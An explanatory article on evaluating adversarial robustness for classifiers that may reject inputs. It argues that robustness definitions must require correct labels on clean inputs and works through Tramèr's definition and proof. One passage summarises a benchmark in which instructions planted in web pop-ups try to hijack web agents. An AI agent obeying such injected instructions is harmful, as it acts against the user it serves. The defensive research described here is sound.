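# Always-rejecting defences: why robustness definitions must require correct classification of clean inputs

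## Classifiers that may reject an input, and attacks on them

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that gives each input a label. Some classifiers may also reject an input by returning no label. If a classifier rejects every input, no attacker can make it return a wrong label, so it gets a perfect score on a security test that counts only wrong labels, even though it is useless.

*Robust Privacy* (2026) tests a defence against attackers who try to extract information through a model's answers. It switches rejection off for these tests, explaining that an attacker otherwise "might fail simply because the model refuses to answer", which would make the defence look more effective than it is. Switching rejection off isn't an option when rejection is itself the defence. The test then has to penalise rejection somehow, and the right penalty depends on what attackers can do and what rejection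 is for.

### Adversarial examples

A photo classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "truck". Most photo classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights, until the outputs match the known labels of many example pictures. Bunzel reports in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, correctly labels 99.5% of the test pictures, which are not used in training. Clean inputs are pictures like these, taken from the ordinary data and not altered by an attacker.

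Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this accuracy is fragile. They searched for the small change to a picture that would most increase a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change was enough to make the network mislabel the picture. The altered picture is an adversarial example, meaning an input built to make a system give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a network correctly labels a photograph "panda" but gives another label to a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first. Szegedy and colleagues also found that the same alteration could mislead a different network trained on different pictures.

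Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixel values, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. Their attack computes which direction of change in each pixel value raises the network's error, then shifts all the values by ε in those directions at once. One CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 87% of the images they altered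 in this way.

### The perturbation budget

Robustness is a meaningful question only if the attacker's changes are limited. If he may replace the panda with a picture of a truck, then "truck" is the right answer. An attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half of its range can also turn any picture into the same uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and no classifier can recover the original label from that.

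A definition of robustness first specifies how to measure the distance between inputs and sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest distance the attacker may move a clean input. For images, the usual choice is the ℓ∞ distance ("ell-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values separately by up to eight steps, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

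*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These values come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget. A changed answer can be called a mistake only if this condition holds.

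Real attackers are not bound by such a budget. In an example from Laidlaw and Feizi's *Playing it Safe* (2019), stickers on a stop sign may make a detection system report a speed limit sign, and a sticker changes some pixels by far more than eight steps. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that small bounded changes are a "highly limited" model of the threat. They justify the model by arguing that a system that fails even against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers, and that a precise limit at least allows researchers to compare defences.

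### Worst-case evaluation and standard robust risk

Once the budget is fixed, robustness depends on the worst input within it, and random testing is a poor way to find that input. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one directly.

The standard measure for a classifier that cannot reject follows from this. In the notation of Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, let f be the classifier, x a clean input with true label y, and d the distance. The robust risk at budget ε is

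> R(f) = E [ max 1{ f(x̂) ≠ y } ], with the maximum over every x̂ such that d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

The term 1{ f(x̂) ≠ y } equals 1 if the classifier gives x̂ a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. The maximum equals 1 if even one permitted x̂ gets a wrong label. E is the average over clean inputs and their labels. Robust risk is therefore the share of clean inputs for which the attacker can cause a wrong label, and robust accuracy is 1 minus robust risk.

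The clean input x is one of the permitted x̂, since its distance from itself is zero. An unperturbed image that the classifier mislabels therefore counts as a robustness failure. If the classifier always answers, its robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy. Papers do not all follow this convention when they define an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the classifier to label the original input correctly, while some require only that the label change.

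Mądry and colleagues had used the same form for adversarial training. They replaced the 0-or-1 count with a smooth measure of error, used an attack to search for the change that makes this error largest, and adjusted the network's weights to make that largest error small. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, and 45.8% when the strongest attack they ran on it could change each pixel value by up to eight steps.

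Such figures need care, because nobody can check every permitted input. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture has seventeen choices, the number of permitted variants has nearly 3,800 digits. Finding the exact worst case is intractable in general, so evaluators run attacks and count how many succeed. A better attack might succeed where these fail, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Other methods prove that no attack can succeed on certain inputs, which gives a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one.

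Robustness has improved slowly since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is almost six points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved to this day".

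### Why add a reject option

Robust classification requires the right label on every altered input, but a weaker guarantee is often enough for the user. Laidlaw and Feizi observe that a diagnostic model under attack could give no diagnosis and tell the user that further tests are necessary, and that a self-driving car that cannot identify an object could come to a controlled stop or ask a human to take over. These responses are much better than a confident mistake, and the system can make them without finding the right label.

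The idea is much older than adversarial examples. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970. Systems in use today also work this way, including one used in German breast-cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that scores each examination from 0 (unsuspicious) to 1 (suspicious) and applies two thresholds. It tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. Another 1.5% scored high enough to trigger an alert if a radiologist using the software judged them unsuspicious. The software gave no label to the remaining 42% or so, which radiologists read without its help.

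Automated lane keeping in cars has a rough counterpart to rejection. Under United Nations (UNECE) rules, the system can issue a "transition demand" for the driver to take over, and any on-board display that the driver is using for something else must switch off at that moment. The car hands over the whole task of driving rather than the labelling of one picture, but the reasoning is similar. Users also notice when a system lacks this option. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove et al., 2026) complained: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

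### Confidence scores and thresholds

A reject option adds one more possible output to the list of labels. Tramèr writes it ⊥ and calls a classifier with this extra output a detector, since its purpose is to detect inputs that an attacker has altered. The name can be slightly misleading, because a detector in this sense still labels the inputs it accepts.

The simplest way to build a classifier that can reject inputs is to use the scores that the network already produces. Most networks compute a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and the scores add up to 1, like probabilities. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) takes the largest score as the confidence and returns ⊥ if it is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a picture that scores 0.93 for "frog" gets the label "frog", while one that scores 0.55 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog" gets ⊥. Other designs put a separate filter in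 front of the classifier, or train the network to produce ⊥ as an additional output.

Raising the threshold prevents some mistakes but also rejects some inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Hendrickx and colleagues call a classifier inadequate for practical use if it answers almost always with low accuracy or rarely with high accuracy. Researchers who study rejection without an attacker measure this trade-off using coverage, the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk, the error rate on accepted inputs.

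A classifier's largest score is a weak signal for detecting attacks. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the classifier cannot reliably tell the labels apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A low top score suggests ambiguity, but their survey lists adversarial examples among the causes of novelty, about which an ordinary classifier's scores carry little information. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network gave its wrong labels on altered CIFAR-10 images an average probability of 96.6%, so a threshold of 0.8 or even 0.9 would have let many of them through.

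A detector makes the attacker's job harder, since he needs an input that both gets a wrong label and passes the detector's threshold. Attacks can aim for both at once, and Laidlaw and Feizi built six that do. Researchers still propose new detectors, and *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) is a recent example.

### One network at four thresholds

To illustrate the trade-off with a hypothetical example, suppose we have one network, 1,000 clean images with known labels, and a fixed budget ε. We change only the threshold, so the network and its scores stay the same. The accept-all setting has a threshold of zero, so every image gets a label. The moderate and strict settings raise the threshold, and the reject-all setting puts it above 1, higher than any possible score.

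An image is attackable here if the classifier accepts and mislabels at least one input within the budget, including the clean image itself. These counts can be exact because the example is invented, whereas counts for real classifiers almost never are.

| Setting | Clean: correct | Clean: wrong | Clean: rejected | Attackable images | Clean outcome of the attackable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
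| Accept-all | 950 | 50 | 0 | 600 | 550 correct, 50 wrong |
| Moderate | 900 | 20 | 80 | 300 | 270 correct, 20 wrong, 10 rejected |
| Strict | 600 | 5 | 395 | 100 | 80 correct, 5 wrong, 15 rejected |
| Reject-all | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | none |

Every clean image that the network mislabels is attackable, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. The last column also includes rejected images, because rejecting a clean image does not protect the inputs around it. At the moderate setting, the network rejects 80 clean images, but for 10 of them some small change produces a wrong label with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

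Each successive step also removes fewer attackable images and loses more correct labels. Going from accept-all to moderate removes 300 attackable images and loses 50 correct labels. Going from moderate to strict removes another 200 attackable images and loses 300 correct labels. Going from strict to reject-all removes the last 100 attackable images and loses all 600 remaining correct labels.

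## How rejecting everything earns a perfect score, and the requirement that stops it

Several common measures of a detector's security give a perfect score to the reject-all setting in the example of one network at four thresholds.

### How common measures score an always-rejecting detector

Attack error is the share of clean inputs for which some input within the budget gets a wrong label that the detector accepts. In the notation used above for robust risk, it is

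> A(f) = E [ max 1{ f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ], where the maximum is over every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

The symbol ∉ means "is not one of", so the indicator equals 1 only if the output is neither the true label y nor a rejection ⊥. Standard robust risk uses the condition f(x̂) ≠ y instead, which would count ⊥ as a failure. An always-rejecting detector returns ⊥ for every x̂, so the indicator is always 0 and A(f) = 0.

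Laidlaw and Feizi pointed out in 2019 that avoiding such errors has a simple solution, which is to "just abstain on every input". In their sketch of the trade-off, a classifier that does this has 0% adversarial error (their name for attack error) and 100% natural error (their name for clean risk). They therefore minimised a weighted sum of the two errors.

Researchers who add a filter to an existing classifier often report a detection rate instead, which is the share of attacked inputs that the filter rejects. *Learning to Verify* uses a second network, the verifier, to decide whether to accept the label that a fixed classifier gives each picture. The researchers collected 1,000 altered pictures that made the classifier return a wrong label the researchers had chosen, and counted how many the verifier accepted. On CIFAR-10 it accepted about 57% of them when the attacks stayed within 8/255.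 A verifier that rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

The 57% is informative only because the researchers also limited how often the verifier could reject clean pictures. They chose thresholds meant to reject about 5% of them, and reported that the verifier rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean test pictures. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues recommends reporting accuracy on clean inputs and, for defences that reject inputs, drawing an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false rejection rate as the threshold varies. Every ROC curve ends at the point where the detector rejects everything and both rates are 100%.

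A third option is to divide the number of mistakes by the number of inputs the detector accepts. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) does this for attacked inputs. It counts the test inputs for which the attacker finds a version that the detector accepts but the classifier mislabels, then divides by the number for which the attacker finds any accepted version, altered or not. For a detector that always rejects, this gives 0/0, which is undefined.

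That is a weak safeguard, because it excludes only a detector that rejects everything. A detector that accepts just one test picture, and correctly labels every version of it that it accepts, still gets a perfect score of 0/1. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* prevents this by setting the threshold on clean pictures alone, so that a network can reject at most 1% of those it would have labelled correctly. The paper calls rejecting a significant fraction of such pictures "unacceptable". Under this rule, its network had an error of 39.1% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with 56.0% for a network with ordinary adversarial training. The comparison is meaningful because both networks had to keep at least 99% of their correct clean answers.

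### A fault of degree

Attack error is misleading well before a detector rejects everything. In the running example, it is 0.60 at the accept-all setting, 0.30 at moderate, 0.10 at strict and 0 at reject-all. By this measure, strict is three times as good as moderate, even though it correctly labels only 600 of the 1,000 clean images and moderate correctly labels 900. The error rate among accepted clean images also makes strict look better, falling from 5% at accept-all to 2.2% at moderate and 0.8% at strict.

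For any network, not just this invented one, attack error never rises when a detector rejects additional inputs. Suppose that detector g rejects everything that detector f rejects, plus some further inputs, and otherwise returns the same labels. Any input that g accepts and mislabels is one that f also accepts and mislabels, so g's attack error cannot be higher than f's. If an engineer chooses the threshold by attack error alone, rejecting everything will therefore always be among the best options. The same argument applies to the detection rate on a fixed set of attacked inputs, which never falls as the detector rejects more.

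Theoretical work on particular classifiers has found the same tradeoff. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that, for problems with two possible labels, an abstaining classifier can gain robustness only by performing worse on unaltered inputs, whatever method selects the inputs on which it abstains.

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves a guarantee for an algorithm that abstains when an input is further than a distance τ from the known examples. Its robust error counts wrong labels but not abstentions. Reducing τ lowers the proved upper limit on this error but makes the algorithm abstain more often. The paper warns that a high abstention rate makes the algorithm answer "don't know" on natural examples too, which leads to a "trivial non-accurate classifier".

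Nobody would submit an always-rejecting detector to a conference, but a defence can move a long way towards rejecting everything without anyone intending it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a recent case. A web agent is an AI system that operates websites for a user, and an attacker can try to hijack it by placing instructions on a page, for example in a pop-up. The researchers further trained an existing detector of such attacks, WARD-2B, on their own attack pages. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 91.5% to 0% against one agent and from 87.0% to 0% against another.

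The problem looks solved only because those numbers leave out false alarms. On harmless versions of the pages, in which legitimate notices replaced the attacker's instructions, the retrained detector's false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the first agent and from 1.1% to 76.7% for the second. The detector seems to have started flagging pop-ups in general, since its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from a separate collection also rose, from 0% to 45.6% and 42.1%.

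A defence can reject harmless inputs even without retraining. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* also tested a defence called DeAction on ten websites, using one clean page and one page with an ordinary cookie banner from each. With one of the two agents, DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs. An alarm that interrupts a task differs somewhat from a missing label on a photograph, but it inconveniences the user in a similar way, and the rate of successful attacks does not measure this.

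### Tramèr's definition

Tramèr puts the cost of rejecting clean inputs into the definition of robustness itself. For a detector f, his robust risk with detection at budget ε is

> R_det(f) = E [ max 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ], with the maximum over every x̂ such that d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

A detector is robust on a clean input if it gives that input its correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. Robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs on which the detector fails this test. The first condition is the clean-correctness requirement. Rejecting a clean input violates it, because the rejection output ⊥ is not the correct label y. Tramèr includes the requirement because it "eliminates pathological defenses that reject all inputs". He then uses the definition in a proof that relates detectors to classifiers that cannot reject.

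In the running example, the network at the moderate setting fails to label 100 of the 1,000 clean images correctly, because it mislabels 20 and rejects 80. An attacker can also succeed on 270 of the images it labels correctly, which brings the total to 370 failures by this measure. At the strict setting, 400 images fail without any attack and another 80 fail under attack, for a total of 480.

| Setting | Clean risk | Attack error | Robust risk with detection |
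|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-all | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Reject-all | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Reject-all now has the worst possible score instead of the best. The order of moderate and strict also reverses, which matters more in practice because someone might deploy either of them. The definition requires a correct label when nobody interferes with an image and no accepted wrong label when somebody does. Moderate meets this requirement on 630 images and strict on 520.

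The accept-all setting scores 0.60 on both attack error and robust risk with detection. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that Tramèr's measure reduces to standard robust risk for any classifier that never rejects. Researchers can therefore compare detectors and ordinary classifiers on one scale.

### What the requirement adds, and why it says "correct"

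The condition f(x) ≠ y holds when the detector either mislabels the clean input or rejects it. Attack error already counts the mislabelled clean inputs, because the attacker can leave an input unchanged, so the condition adds only the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues likewise note that under this measure "rejection incurs an error only for clean inputs".

Robust risk with detection is therefore the attack error plus the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects and an attacker cannot exploit. At the moderate setting, the network rejects 80 clean images, of which 10 are attackable anyway, so the requirement adds 70 failures, giving 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37. At the strict setting, it adds 380, giving 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48. The stricter threshold is worse overall because it lowers the attack error by 0.20 but raises the share added by clean rejections by 0.31.

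Logically, the definition could require only that the detector accept the clean input x. A detector that accepts x, and accepts no wrong label anywhere within the budget, must have labelled x correctly, so the word "correct" looks redundant.

The requirement to classify clean inputs correctly is not redundant in evaluations that attack only inputs the classifier already labels correctly, as many do. This is a natural choice if an adversarial example means an alteration that turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Learning to Verify* follows this convention, so its attack score excludes mistakes on clean pictures. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, its classifier correctly labelled 74.3% of the test pictures before any attack, so about a quarter of them could never count as successful attacks. The paper reports clean accuracy separately, but readers have to combine the two results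 themselves.

Suppose an evaluator follows this convention and requires only that the detector accept clean inputs. At the moderate setting, he would count 80 rejected images and 270 successful attacks, for a total of 350 failures, but miss the 20 clean images that the network mislabels. The undercount is much larger for a classifier that confidently mislabels every clean image. It rejects no clean input and leaves the evaluator nothing to attack, so he would record no failures. If he instead requires the correct label for each clean input, he counts all 370 failures at the moderate setting, and the classifier that mislabels everything fails on every image, whichever inputs he attacks.

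There is also a practical reason to keep the word. The argument that it is redundant assumes that somebody checks every x̂ within the budget, including x. Real attacks are searches, and a search that begins at a random point near x may never try x itself. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* used many random starting points and found that starting from the unaltered image was also effective against its own network. Testing the detector once on each clean input takes little compute, and requiring a "correct label" makes this test part of the evaluation.

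### How the combined risk relates to its parts

Many papers report clean risk and attack error separately, without the combined figure. A reader can still work out roughly what it must be. Consider the clean inputs that the detector fails to label correctly, and the clean inputs that an attacker can exploit. Robust risk with detection is the share of inputs that belong to at least one of these groups. It cannot be smaller than either group's share, and it cannot be larger than the two shares added together:

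> max(clean risk, attack error) ≤ R_det(f) ≤ clean risk + attack error.

Adding the two shares counts some inputs twice, so the exact value is the sum minus the overlap. At the moderate setting, 30 images belong to both groups (the 20 mislabelled ones and 10 of the rejected ones), so the combined risk is 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.37. Every clean input that the detector accepts and mislabels is in the overlap, so the combined risk equals the sum only if the detector mislabels none of the clean inputs it accepts and those it rejects have no attackable neighbours. At the accept-all setting, all 50 clean failures are also attackable, so the combined risk equals the attack error.

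The gap between the two limits equals the smaller of clean risk and attack error, and it is often narrow enough for the limits to be useful. The limits are 0.30 and 0.40 for the moderate setting, and 0.40 and 0.50 for the strict setting. Since the lower limit for strict equals the upper limit for moderate, a reader could tell even without the overlap counts that strict is no better than moderate by this measure.

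Papers on detection often report the false rejection rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the classifier's error on clean inputs. Tramèr adds the three to get an upper limit on robust risk with detection. He calls this limit "quite pessimistic" because one picture can contribute to more than one term, so the true risk may be lower.

*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) shows how this sum can guide detector design by computing it at each threshold and reporting the smallest value. At a threshold that rejects every input, the false rejection rate alone adds 1 to the sum, so that threshold would be selected only if every other threshold scored at least as badly. A search based on the detection rate alone would have selected it.

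The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a popular measure that summarises a detector's performance at all thresholds in a single number. Tramèr could not derive a useful limit on robust risk from an AUC, because it does not give the pair of error rates at any particular threshold. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* leaves out the AUC because much of the curve describes thresholds at which the detector rejects far too many clean inputs to be usable.

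### The constant classifier

The always-rejecting detector is easy to confuse with a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, such as "truck". The constant classifier is also useless, but no attacker can change its output, so it is perfectly robust if robustness means only that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged.

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls a classifier "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same output to two inputs that a human judge would consider close together. The paper notes that a classifier that gives every input the same output meets this definition but is "a useless model", and adds that the goal should be a classifier that is both strong-robust and precise.

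The two systems fail in different ways. The constant classifier never rejects anything and labels every picture a truck. On CIFAR-10, this is correct for the tenth of the test pictures that are trucks, but every other picture has an accepted wrong label before the attacker does anything. The table shows the scores of both systems. Prediction-change risk, in the top row, is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget alters the output.

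| Measure | Always-rejecting detector | Classifier that always answers "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change risk | 0 | 0 |
| Attack error | 0 | 0.90 |
| False rejection rate | 1.00 | 0 |
| Robust risk with detection | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Comparing outputs with the true label catches the constant classifier but not the always-rejecting detector, because a rejection is not a wrong label. Limiting the false rejection rate catches the detector but misses the constant classifier, which never rejects. Requiring the correct label on the clean input rules out both.

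A constant classifier and an always-rejecting model can also both satisfy the same definition. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a model globally robust if, for any two inputs within distance ε of each other, it gives them the same label or rejects at least one. A model can achieve this by keeping a strip of rejected inputs, at least ε wide, between regions with different labels. A constant classifier satisfies the definition without a strip. An always-rejecting model satisfies it too, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that labelling every point ⊥ (reject) would do so "trivially".

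They keep that definition but change the score to verified-robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that provably keep the same label under any change within the budget. They also train the model as if ⊥ were an extra label that is never correct, which penalizes it for rejecting any training example. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier would have a verified-robust accuracy of 10%, and an always-rejecting model would have 0%.

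### Prediction change and error

The constant classifier is an extreme case of a wider disagreement about what counts as a successful attack. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by what each compares with the classifier's output on the altered input x̂. Let c(x) be the true label of x.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Risk when the attacker may change nothing |
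|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x̂) ≠ f(x) | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | f(x̂) ≠ c(x) | the ordinary error rate |
| Error region | f(x̂) ≠ c(x̂) | the ordinary error rate |

Prediction-change risk does not depend on the true label, so a constant classifier can have a risk of zero. The standard robust risk of Mądry and colleagues is the corrupted-instance version, and Tramèr's measure extends it to detectors. Diochnos and colleagues note that all three definitions agree when the classifier labels every clean input correctly and no permitted change alters the true label. Researchers who attack only correctly labelled pictures with tiny changes are close to meeting both conditions, so the choice of definition may seem unimportant to them.

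Diochnos and colleagues studied how much the definitions can differ, using a problem simple enough to solve with algebra. An input is a string of random bits, and its true label is "yes" if every bit on a certain list equals 1. The classifier applies the same kind of rule, but its list may be wrong. The attacker flips bits, and robustness is the average number of flips the attacker needs. The prediction-change definition gives a robustness of almost exactly half the length of the classifier's list, whatever the true list contains. The error-region definition gives at most one more than the length of the shorter list.

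For example, suppose that the true rule answers "yes" only when 5 particular bits are all 1, while the classifier requires those 5 and 95 others to be 1. The classifier answers "no" for practically every string, so it is nearly constant, yet it is wrong on only about 3% of random strings. To change its answer, an attacker must set all 100 bits to 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. To make it wrong, the attacker only has to set the 5 bits in the true rule to 1, so that the true answer becomes "yes" while the classifier still returns "no". Robustness is therefore about 50 under the prediction-change definition and at most 6 under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues found that FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces overlong lists of this kind for many true rules.

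The corrupted-instance definition does not reveal the weakness here either, because it compares the classifier's "no" with the string's label before the attack. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition as the default. For photographs, however, nobody has a true label for every altered version. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the error-region definition as typically not measurable for this reason, and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. An evaluator can apply the corrupted-instance definition using existing labels, but must choose a budget small enough that the true label stays the same.

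*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if the attacker's budget is too large. It contrasts two ideas of robustness, one that the output should match the true label and another that the output should stay the same when the input changes. The corrupted-instance definition follows the second idea and requires the output to match the clean input's true label after every permitted change. If a permitted change can alter the true label, even a classifier that is right about every input fails. In one of the paper's examples, the true label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so the perfect classifier has a robust risk of 1 as soon as the attacker may flip a single bit.

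As the attacker's budget grows, the corrupted-instance definition increasingly favours constant answers. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that when the attacker can reach every possible input, a constant function has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, whereas the true labelling has the lowest error-region risk.

If the attacker can turn any picture into any other, a reject option does not help, even when the detector must classify clean inputs correctly. Suppose a detector is robust on both a clean panda and a clean truck. It must then classify both correctly. But the attacker can turn the panda picture into the truck picture, which the detector accepts as "truck", so the detector is not robust on the panda. A detector can therefore be robust on clean inputs of only one label, and a classifier that always answers with the most common label already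 gets the best possible score.

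## Detection compared with classification: the proof, and a check of fourteen published detectors

Tramèr begins with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is an ordinary classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 4/255. Defence B is a detector that is robust on 90% of pictures at 8/255, meaning that it labels the clean picture correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within the budget. In 2022, an expert would have distrusted the claim for A, because the best classifier trained without outside data managed about 79% at 4/255. The claim for B was harder to judge, because many researchers considered detection the easier task, but the attacker in B has twice the budget. Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent if computing time doesn't matter.

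### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's Theorem 4 applies to any detector. Let α be the detector's clean risk and β its robust risk with detection at budget ε. The theorem shows how to construct a classifier that never rejects, whose clean risk is at most α and whose standard robust risk at budget ε/2 is at most β.

The recipe uses the detector as it is, without further training. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier follows these steps:

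1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If the search finds nothing, return a random label.

When the detector labels a clean input correctly, the classifier returns the same label at step 1, so its clean risk cannot be higher than the detector's.

For attacked inputs, suppose that an attacker moves a clean input x by at most ε/2 and makes the classifier return a wrong label for the result, x̂. The proof shows that the detector must already have failed on x at budget ε, whichever step produced the wrong label:

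- If it came from step 1, the detector accepted x̂ with a wrong label, and x̂ is within ε of x.
- If it came from step 2, the detector accepted some other input x′ with a wrong label. Since x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, x′ is at most ε from x. The factor of two in the theorem comes from this addition.
- If it came from step 3, the detector rejects everything within ε/2 of x̂. The clean input x lies in that range, so the detector rejects x and violates the clean-correctness requirement.

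The detector therefore fails on every clean input where the classifier fails, so the classifier's robust risk is at most β.

### Why the detector must accept the clean input

Only the argument about random labels uses the clean-correctness requirement. Without it, rejecting x would not count as a failure, and there would be no contradiction when the search finds nothing. An always-rejecting detector has an attack error of 0 on any data and at any budget, so the theorem would then falsely imply that a perfectly robust classifier exists for every problem. The classifier built from this detector reaches step 3 every time and guesses, so on CIFAR-10 it would be right one time in ten.

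A simple example shows the difference. Suppose each input is a single number, the only clean inputs are 0 (label A) and 1 (label B), and the attacker's budget is 0.4. The detector returns A within 0.05 of 0, returns B within 0.05 of 1, and rejects everything else. It is robust on both clean inputs. An attacker starting at 0, for example, can reach any number from −0.4 to 0.4, and the detector either labels that number A or rejects it.

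The theorem guarantees a classifier that is robust at 0.2. Suppose the attacker moves 0 to 0.2. The detector rejects 0.2, so the classifier searches from 0 to 0.4. It finds accepted numbers between 0 and 0.05, all labelled A, and correctly returns A. The search always reaches the clean input because it extends 0.2 in each direction, which is the furthest the attacker can move an input. Here the attacker has moved it the full 0.2, so the clean input is at the edge of the search range.

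If we replace the detector with one that always rejects, the same search from 0 to 0.4 finds no accepted input. The classifier therefore picks A or B at random and is wrong half the time, even on the unaltered inputs 0 and 1.

We can also apply the theorem to the network with four thresholds. The table compares the robust accuracy the theorem guarantees at ε/2 with the figure we would get if we used attack error instead of robust risk with detection.

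| Setting | Guaranteed robust accuracy at ε/2 | Figure from attack error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-all | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Strict | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Reject-all | 0 | 1.00 |

The columns differ by the share of clean images that the network rejects and that an attacker cannot exploit. The classifier's search may find nothing for these images.

Cryptographic definitions of a defence include a similar condition. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a defender publishes a classifier, an attacker replies with a batch of inputs, and the defender may flag the batch as an attack. "Soundness" requires that, for every attacker, either the classifier's error on the batch stays low or the defender flags the batch. A defender who flags every batch satisfies soundness but fails "completeness", which requires the defender not to flag a batch of ordinary data.

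### The analogy with error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares Theorem 4 to a standard result about sending messages over a noisy line. Suppose a sender protects one bit by sending it three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets something like 010 or 110, which is not a valid codeword, so she knows an error has occurred. She can try to recover the message by choosing the nearest codeword. This works if noise turned 000 into 010, but if it turned 000 into 110, the nearest codeword is 111, which is wrong. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

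Clean inputs correspond to codewords, and the attacker's changes correspond to noise. Rejecting an altered input corresponds to detecting an error, and the classifier's search for an accepted input nearby corresponds to choosing the nearest codeword. Like an always-rejecting defence, a receiver who treats every message as damaged, including 000 and 111, never misses an error. But she can't recover any message, because she has no valid codewords to choose from.

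### Turning a classifier into a detector

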